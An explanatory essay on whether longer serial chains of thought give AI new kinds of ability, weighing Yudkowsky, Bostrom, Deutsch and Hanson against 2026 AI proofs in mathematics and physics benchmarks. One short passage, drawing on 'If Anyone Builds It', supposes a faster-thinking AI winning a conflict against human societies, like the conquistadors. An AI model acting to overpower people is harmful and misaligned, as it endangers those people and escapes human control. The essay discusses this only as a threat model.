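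Science is a better test. By Yudkowsky's estimate, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. If this is because each discovery depends on the one before, a faster mind would gain far more than a larger team. But scientists also share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, and their institutions waste talent. Yudkowsky thinks such human failings are the more likely cause. That weakens his evidence, because many copies of an AI might work well together if they shared their thoughts directly, even though large numbers of scientists do not.

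Waiting for equipment can also limit what faster thinking achieves. Physicists wait years for particle accelerators, and Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast might just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Progress in theoretical mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, so if longer chains of sequential steps bring new abilities, mathematics is a natural place to look for them.

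Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, and his overall case doesn't depend on speed. He writes that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences".

### Bostrom on speed and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes faster thinking from better thinking. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence gets its power from many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Running longer chains of steps in the same time would, on its own, give a machine only the advantage of speed.

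Bostrom supports the distinction with examples from animals and from people who lack one specific mental ability. A chimpanzee couldn't do algebra just by thinking faster, and someone who can't follow a melody won't learn to by listening for longer. Some abilities seem to depend on having the right mental machinery, and if so, people may lack the machinery for others.

But extra steps can also make answers better. Leela Chess Zero gained 440 rating points from search, with no change to its network. An opponent who saw only its moves would think it had become a better player. A mind may improve in the same way if it can use each extra step to check and correct its earlier judgments. The improvement still depends on how good those judgments are, because a player with no sense of which positions are promising would gain much less from the same search.

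Faster thinking of the same quality could still decide a conflict, because finding a response too late may be as bad as never finding one. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI might need to be far superior in only one or two ways, and gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated large societies without having different brains.

### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers". A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks explanation has a similar threshold, and that anyone who can create, criticize and improve explanations can eventually understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, machines could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can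 increase both by using computers.

On this view, a longer chain of sequential steps could help a machine find an idea sooner, but people would be capable of grasping any idea it found.

Yudkowsky argues against a similar claim in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, the "General Intelligence Theorem" that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. Some people, he writes, probably cannot understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never bored, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. But they still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because their own brain would have no suitable way to represent it. He adds that even an immortal mouse would count as universal by this standard.

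This is a strong reply to anyone who infers universal understanding from universal computation. It is weaker against Deutsch, who doesn't equate understanding with moving symbols around. A person who fails at linear algebra might succeed with a better teacher, more interest or another ten years. But this defense makes the claim very hard to test, because its supporters can always blame a failure on too little time or a poor explanation.

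Even if Deutsch is right, and people could in principle understand an idea that takes 500 years to learn, no one lives long enough to learn it. Deutsch's best answer is that explanations get shorter. A student today can learn in a semester what took mathematicians centuries to work out, because later mathematicians found better concepts.

### Hanson on untested abstractions

The economist Robin Hanson distrusts this style of argument. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that people should test them on familiar cases before using them to predict the distant future. Economists have checked their ideas about growth against many countries and periods, but nobody has observed a mind whose chains of thought became a thousand times longer.

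Yudkowsky replies that familiar cases can mislead when the new thing differs from all of them more than they differ from one another. People also disagree about which cases are relevant. Hanson compares advanced AI to the spread of agriculture, Ray Kurzweil compares it to the steady improvement of computer chips, and one skeptic compares it to failed prophecies of a new world.

The history of computers provides a partial test. The speed of a single processor rose quickly for decades and then, as Yudkowsky notes, hardly increased after 2004. AI made most of its progress after that, helped by more parallel hardware. If serial speed had been the main thing missing, AI should have stalled. But models have recently also improved by writing longer chains of thought, so serial depth may still become a bottleneck even though it was not the first one.

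When someone expects AI to have an ability, Hanson also likes to ask why people don't already have it. Yudkowsky often disagrees with him about the answers but calls the question "clearly wise and correct". It is a good question to ask about long chains. Slow neurons are only part of the answer, because people also have paper, computers, colleagues and decades to think.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

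If people are universal explainers, experts should be able to learn what a machine has discovered, even if they might never have discovered it themselves. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess. AlphaZero had never studied human games, so it might have found ideas that human players had missed.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that corresponded to concepts. They kept those that seemed new to human chess and that another network could learn from examples. For each concept, they collected puzzles that illustrated it, along with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

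This gives Deutsch's view some support. From examples alone, the grandmasters picked up useful knowledge that AlphaZero's long computation had produced, without having to repeat the enormous number of games it had learned from.

The evidence is thin, however, because only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The method also favored concepts that are easy to teach, so the researchers may have filtered out any ideas that no person could learn before a grandmaster saw them. Solving more puzzles also doesn't mean that a player understands a concept the way AlphaZero uses it.

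The study is also better evidence about knowledge than about serial depth. AlphaZero gained its concepts over many games, most of which could run in parallel. Learning one of these concepts reduces the number of steps a player needs at the board, as any other kind of practice does.

### Mathematical discoveries with short chains

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and a few of the accounts give some idea of how long the systems worked. These accounts let us ask whether the systems succeeded because they could think in longer chains than people can.

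The Jacobian conjecture was a decades-old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had Claude Fable 5 work on it during the World Cup final on July 19. Several independent mathematicians have since verified the disproof.

If the work took two hours and Fable wrote about 70 tokens a second, roughly its usual speed, no single chain of thought could be longer than about 500,000 tokens. If each token counts as one conscious mental operation, a person could perform that many in 14 to 35 hours.

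A token may contain much more computation than a conscious thought, so a second estimate can count simple operations instead. Even if Fable had 17,000 successive operations per token, about as many as the deepest open models, the chain would contain 8.5 billion. A chain of simple neurons, counting each neuron as 16 operations, would need one to two months to match it. Mathematicians had been working on the conjecture for decades, so they probably had time for enough successive steps. Fable may also have run programs, which would add many more steps, but mathematicians have computers too.

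Anthropic gives more detail about an August result on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros of this function that matter for primes lie on a certain line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do, and an unreleased version of Claude raised this figure to 67.2 percent.

A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The staff member told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and reviewed one another's work. The staff member mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

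Claude wrote 31 million tokens over the two sessions. At 70 tokens a second, one copy could write at most 9 million in a day and a half, so much of the work probably ran in parallel. If 60 copies had split the 31 million evenly, each would have written about 500,000 tokens, close to the upper limit for the Jacobian disproof.

The proof combined recent work by several mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a more concise version for experts, so people can follow the result. The missing step seems to have been noticing that existing results fit together. Wide reading and persistence explain that at least as well as a very long chain of reasoning.

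### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs the day after the announcement.

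Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) gives the length as 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power was used. The blog's pseudonymous author infers that much of the work ran in parallel, because getting from a draft to a finished Lean proof took only about six weeks.

A rough calculation supports this. If a line averages 15 tokens, the finished text contains about 260 million tokens. One copy of a model generating 70 tokens a second would need about six weeks to produce it, even with no failed attempts and no pauses for Lean to check each part. Real work involves many failures, so either many copies worked at once or the model ran on much faster hardware.

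But a proof's serial depth can be much smaller than its length. Suppose a proof has 100,000 lemmas, or intermediate results, and each depends on a few others. The longest chain of dependent lemmas might contain only a few hundred. Once someone has written down what every lemma states, many workers can try to prove them at the same time, and they can easily divide up the checking of the finished proof too. Nobody has published the longest chain in this proof, or the longest chain of reasoning that went into finding it.

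Alpöge also supplied part of the idea. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, so even its most surprising parts have recognizable precedents.

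People may not be able to follow the whole proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At ten pages a day, a reasonable pace for difficult mathematics, one reader would need 68 years to finish it.

A hundred readers could split the draft and finish it in 250 days, but each would know only a hundredth of it. Understanding every detail in one lifetime is nearly impossible for now, though this may change, because Alpöge expects the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Mathematicians often shorten a first proof once they know what it has to achieve.

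A person may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof of about 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says that the draft is far from ready and has several problems. If he can repair it, he will have shown that people could prove the hypothesis without AI. Otherwise, it will remain unclear whether people needed longer chains of steps, better ideas or more years.

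### The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

On December 4, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians already knew that certain four-dimensional spaces match an ordinary sphere when stretched and bent continuously. The conjecture said that they must also match smoothly, without creases, but an internal OpenAI model found spaces that don't.

杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, counts about 465 pages in OpenAI's six papers, which approach the four-dimensional smooth Poincaré conjecture in two ways. OpenAI also provided a Lean proof that a counterexample exists. The papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

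People are already familiar with part of this argument. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, writes that one of the two approaches follows a research program Morrison helped develop. It uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich defined in earlier papers. The Lean proof covers the other approach, so Morrison has published a plan for formalizing the lasagna module approach and invited mathematicians and AI systems to help.

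The difference in length from the Riemann draft is enormous.

| Text | Pages | Time for one reader at ten pages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of the Riemann proof by Alpöge and Claude | More than 250,000 | More than 68 years |
| Masullo's draft | About 900 | 3 months |
| OpenAI's papers on the Poincaré conjecture | About 465 | 7 weeks |

Morrison and 杨 both describe the mathematics but not how long the model worked on it. The papers could have come from one long line of reasoning or from thousands of short attempts, and we can't tell which from their length. But a specialist can read them in a few months and already knows some of the methods, so they are unlikely to contain ideas beyond human understanding.

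### Physics calculations and the value of speed

The clearest gains in speed are on problems that people already know how to solve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra, which could use the internet and run programs, got the right final answer to 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI.

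One problem is to find a particular time in the evolution of a type of black hole. The solver has to find a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, write a program to solve them, and read off the answer. These four steps must happen in order, but each is ordinary work for a specialist. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other experts with the right background would have needed several days.

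They describe such problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends known results with known techniques. Human experts had already solved them all, so solving them can't require an ability that people lack, either in principle or because it would take them too many years. Astra's advantage is in time and cost. A physicist who gets an answer in minutes instead of a week can try many more ideas, and may make a discovery sooner as a result.

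Astra also has an advantage in breadth of knowledge. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Astra still answered 92 percent correctly without internet access, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature.

Despite these scores, AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Chandra and colleagues point out that before calculating, physicists have to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. Faster calculation helps only if a person or machine can do those earlier steps well.

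Speed mattered in a different way in August, when Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this took about eleven days and left no gaps. Mathematicians had understood the proof since the 1990s, so Claude didn't need to discover whether the theorem was true, but a computer-checked version is far more useful after eleven days than after many years.

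### Depth, knowledge, training and search

Longer chains of thought surely contributed to these results, since some tasks are better served by one long attempt than by many short ones. But even if a discovery requires a chain of 100,000 steps, people might still be able to complete that chain.

Knowledge explains several of the successes at least as well. Claude's bound on the zeros came from combining papers that few people would have had in mind at the same time. Quanta Magazine reports on another of Alpöge's AI-assisted proofs, which established the existence of an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Mathematicians now think that paper was wrong, and one said that without the AI, "Maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer." The obstacle was at least partly a mistaken belief that discouraged people from looking.

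Training gives AI another advantage in mathematics. A program can check a Lean proof, so developers can let a model practice on huge numbers of problems and reward it whenever it succeeds. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", and he worries that this includes building better AI. Williams, however, raises the possibility that the skills needed for the Riemann hypothesis don't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model that can prove the hardest theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

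Parallel search also played a part. Most people would give up long before their 650th failed idea, and few mathematicians can assign 60 equally capable colleagues to one problem for a day and a half. These copies can share results, so they work more like a well-organized research group than like researchers attempting the same question separately.

None of the published accounts separates these causes. Claude differs from a mathematician in knowledge, training, reliability, persistence and speed. To measure the effect of depth, researchers would have to keep the model the same and change only how many steps it can take in a row.

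### What would count as a new kind of ability

A convincing experiment would limit the longest chain of reasoning but allow any number of copies of the model, with shared notes. If no number of copies could solve some problems, but the same model solved them with longer chains, the extra depth would probably be the reason.

That would show that depth gives a model new abilities, but people might already have them. For an ability to be new to people too, the chain of steps it requires would have to be longer than a person could manage. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has time for roughly 1 to 3 billion conscious mental operations, at 100 to 250 milliseconds each. By the estimates above, a single copy of Claude could have written at most about 9 million tokens in a row during its successful session on the zeta function. Even if each token counted as one operation, that would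 be less than 1 percent of the operations in a person's career.

The gap may not last. At 2,000 tokens a second, a model could write 1 to 3 billion tokens in about one to two and a half weeks. It would also have to keep them part of one coherent line of work, which is much harder than producing them. MAKER ran for a million steps, but it followed a fixed strategy on a puzzle whose entire state fit into a short note.

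A chain of reasoning that would take a person longer than a career might still lead to an idea that people can learn in an afternoon. To refute Deutsch, a machine would need to discover something that the best human experts could not learn to use, even with years of study and the clearest explanations anyone could produce. One test would be to repeat the AlphaZero study with concepts that networks can readily teach one another, including those that seem impossible for people to learn. If grandmasters could not use some of these concepts even after years of training, that would be evidence of a difference in kind. It still wouldn't show that serial depth was responsible, since the network might have a better way to represent chess positions.

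A slower test is whether the Riemann proof can be shortened. Logicians have known since the 1930s that some short theorems have only extremely long proofs within a given set of axioms, so some important truths may have no proof that people can read. New axioms or concepts sometimes make a proof much shorter, as Deutsch would expect. If mathematicians reduce the 250,000 pages to a few hundred, the length will have been a feature of the first attempt. If people and machines still cannot shorten it after decades of trying, the proof will be a good candidate for something that a machine can produce but no single person can take in.
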